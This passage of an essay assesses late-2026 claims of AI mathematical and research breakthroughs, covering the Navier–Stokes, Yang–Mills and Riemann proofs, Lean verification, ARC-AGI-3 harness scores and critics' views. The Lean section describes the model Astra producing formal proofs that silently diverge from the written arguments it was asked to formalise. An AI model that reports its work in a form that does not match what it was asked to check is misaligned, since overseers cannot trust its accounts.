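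On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the work to about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, running in parallel and exchanging messages. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first copies started. If all 10,000 had run throughout, that would be about a century of machine time. Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

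The copies did the mathematics, but people at OpenAI managed the search:

- They gave different groups of copies different versions of the problem, so that some looked for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a breakdown.
- When a group of nearly 100 copies solved a related problem about fluids without friction, they moved copies from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and supplied the new solution.
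- They used another program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to the rest.

A strict reading of the sixth condition would give people some of the credit for these choices. But none of the choices supplied the proof, and a manager who told mathematicians which problem to work on would not usually claim to have solved it.

Outside mathematicians supplied much more. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. Their method worked, but the combined force was not smooth enough to meet the institute's rules, and Quanta Magazine reports that making it smooth was the remaining step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. Using their work doesn't disqualify the machine, because it was public and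 any human team could have used it too.

The dispute over unpublished work is more serious. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. OpenAI started its project after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to them, that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Nobody outside the company can check either statement. OpenAI also points out that its solution to the frictionless problem covers a different case from theirs.

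Even a rumour is useful, because it suggests that a problem can now be solved. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that rumours can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" before the original researchers have finished. OpenAI seems to have learned little about the method from this rumour, though, since the company tried every open Millennium problem.

### What Lean can and cannot confirm

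Anyone can run the public Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) compares it with the written paper and finds that the two do not match. For example, one estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

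They use school algebra to illustrate the problem. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Checking the Lean code therefore confirmed that the theorem was true, but not that the original argument was right.

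Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If so, the machine has still found a proof, and the mismatch mainly hinders mathematicians who want to learn from the paper.

In August, OpenAI announced ten results from a pre-release version of Astra, with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none had been peer reviewed. Mathematicians then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other people's papers without proper credit. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

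On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many have Lean versions, and the company warns that the rest could contain errors. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he does not claim to understand any of them. His check covers the logic, but not whether each formal statement matches its problem or whether the result is new and interesting.

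OpenAI has made a mistaken claim of novelty before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, one of its vice-presidents, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

OpenAI made an even larger claim on 26 October 2026, saying that a model had solved half of another Millennium problem by giving Yang–Mills theory a rigorous mathematical foundation. Physicists use the theory to describe subatomic forces. Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". They said nothing about the other half of the problem, because the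 proof doesn't address it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came from Anthropic. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about where a certain function equals zero. If he was right, the count of primes below any number differs from its predicted value as little as possible. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the rule, and released 17 million lines of Lean code.

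Other Lean users spent the next day checking it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
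4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. These checks leave almost no doubt that the theorem is true, although hardly anyone can explain the proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

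Credit for the proof is harder to assign. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* summarises his account, in which he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". In an article reproduced by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

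If that is right, the proof shows what an expert and a machine can do together. To find out how much the expert contributed, someone would have to give the same model the problem many times without advice and publish the results. For now, the Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of what machines can do with little mathematical guidance, though the correctness of the Riemann proof is better established.

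On the same day, colleagues of Alessandro Masullo released his unfinished proof, which takes a completely different route. Masullo had worked on the hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI. His former supervisor considered the proof credible, but several people have since used AI to find possible problems with it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. If Masullo can repair it, he will have done unaided what Alpöge needed Claude's help to do, though it took him far longer.

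The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge and Buckmaster also say they have proved that a fluid can break down with no outside force. As of 22 November, nobody outside their team had checked that claim (Hindustan Times, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*).

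These results go well beyond matching an answer key. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already concluded in July that AI results were an existence proof of "highly significant contributions to research mathematics". But they don't show that machines are now better than mathematicians at mathematics as a whole, because choosing good questions is part of the job and companies announce the problems their models solved. Posts collected in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* report that, after OpenAI published Astra's ten results in August, other people got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove one of them too. Knowing which answer to look for may have helped, but the success of those models suggests that Astra's achievement was partly due to somebody asking it the right question.

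### One model, two scores

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can matter. The test is a set of small video games without instructions. Players work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored less than 1%.

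In September the foundation gave Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the program that shows the model each screen, keeps a record of the game and carries out the model's moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The higher one came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to a model at any moment.

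A game can produce a longer record than a model can use well, so parts of the record have to be shortened or dropped. A player who forgets that a door is locked will waste moves trying it again. With better record-keeping, the same model can act on what it has already learned.

The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, because everyone gets the same harness, but 99.9% is more relevant to what a complete system can do. Keeping records needn't disqualify the higher score, since we don't usually consider it cheating when a mathematician keeps notes. Under the sixth condition, it matters whether the features are general. OpenAI's record-keeping is part of the machine if it works equally well on any long task, though engineers would deserve some of the credit if they had designed it around what succeeds in these games. Testers could find out by using it unchanged on a new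 kind of task.

Neither score is evidence of superintelligence. OpenAI says on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates" the test, but the test's standard is human performance. Greg Kamradt of the foundation says on the same page that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and he calls this effectively human-level on the test. Matching people at unfamiliar games is impressive for a machine that nobody built to play them, but a superintelligence would have to surpass people.

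### Persuasion, forecasting and the rest

Two other results come closer to beating experts. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, a group including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than stated opinions, because anyone can say they agree. The result also makes persuasiveness an even poorer test of a machine's policy advice.

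An AI forecaster also won one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. In the summer 2025 cup, the best AI, from the British start-up Mantic, had come eighth. But one win among many entrants depends partly on luck, and the strongest human forecasters may not have entered. Several wins in a row against a team of the best forecasters would be much more convincing.

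Large gaps remain on broader tests. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. The leading model in September 2026 scored 61.4%. Some of the missing 38.6 points may be due to errors in the exam, as with the programming tests that OpenAI audited. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers, although the exam's makers thought the share was lower. No single person could score 61.4% across so many subjects, but a panel of one good specialist in each subject presumably could, and a superintelligence would have to beat that panel.

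A model's performance also varies from test to test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that in OpenAI's tables, Astra came last on Humanity's Last Exam but got perfect or almost perfect scores on other tests. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical security flaws. The score may have dropped because the new tasks are harder, or because Astra had seen the historical flaws in training.

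Research without a clear score is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from AI papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. When the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

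Two cases is a very small sample, authors may prefer their own way of answering a question, and newer models might do better. But the study tests the part of research that Lean cannot check, such as whether an experiment answers the question and whether the conclusion is worth having. Models from the same year could prove previously unproved theorems and still produce research that specialists would not accept.

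Testers are also running out of suitable tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and it considers anything longer unreliable with its present tasks. A specialist in the imagined trial would spend about 120 working hours, or three weeks, on each task, which is more than seven times as long. METR would need many such tasks, and people to do them all for comparison. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that some systems can already do much longer work, but we can't infer from one success how often they would complete an ordinary three-week task.

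The most disputed claim outside mathematics concerns biology. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Part of the discovery is Claude's if it drew a conclusion that the group had missed, but if it was given the main finding, it may have contributed little more than a capable assistant would. A full record of the researchers' exchanges with Claude would show which is closer to the truth. Such a record matters much more here than it does for the Riemann proof, because the enzyme finding can't be proved in Lean.

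### How the critics and the laboratories read these results

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text teaches a system too little about how the physical world works. The mathematical results don't refute him, because a proof is made of symbols and a program can check it. But they make it hard to defend the stronger claim that such systems can only rearrange what people have already written. LeCun's objection is to present methods. He has spent years working on other ways to build intelligent machines, which would make little sense if he thought such machines were impossible.

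In the same month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, disputed that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). He usually argues that such models are unreliable on cases unlike those they learned from. Astra's drop on the rebuilt ExploitBench fits this argument, but its performance on unfamiliar games is evidence against it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, although it gave Astra a score of 99.9%.

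The laboratories put more weight on the direction of change. OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model and says the Navier–Stokes proof is further evidence of a new period in AI progress. It describes its progress in automating research more modestly, as an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks while people set the priorities. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the work on developing its AI, up from less than 1% in February, but it used its own models to make that rating. Both companies have a commercial interest in such claims, and Anthropic's figures don't come from a test that outsiders could repeat.

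LeCun and Marcus describe how much these systems lack, while the laboratories describe how quickly the systems are improving, and both sides can be right about their evidence. A demonstration would have to show that one system already exceeds the best people by a wide margin in virtually every domain, and no published result comes close to showing that.

| Condition | Status at the start of December 2026 | Main reason |
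|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Met in mathematics, partly met elsewhere | Nobody had solved the problems before, but Astra's score on one security test fell sharply when the tasks changed |
| Independent checks of every attempt | Partly met | Outsiders have checked major proofs thoroughly, but companies publish few of their models' failures |
| A wide, agreed margin over the best human teams | Partly met | Machines have solved problems that defeated experts for decades and have out-persuaded champion debaters, but nobody set a margin beforehand |
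| Equal resources | Met in mathematics, mostly untested elsewhere | Mathematicians had the same published work and far more time |
| Nearly the whole range of intellectual work | Unmet | The clearest successes are in a few fields, and specialists rejected the open-ended research |
| Credit only for the machine's own work | Partly met | Astra worked alone on the Erdős problems, but people guided the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and the enzyme claim is in dispute |
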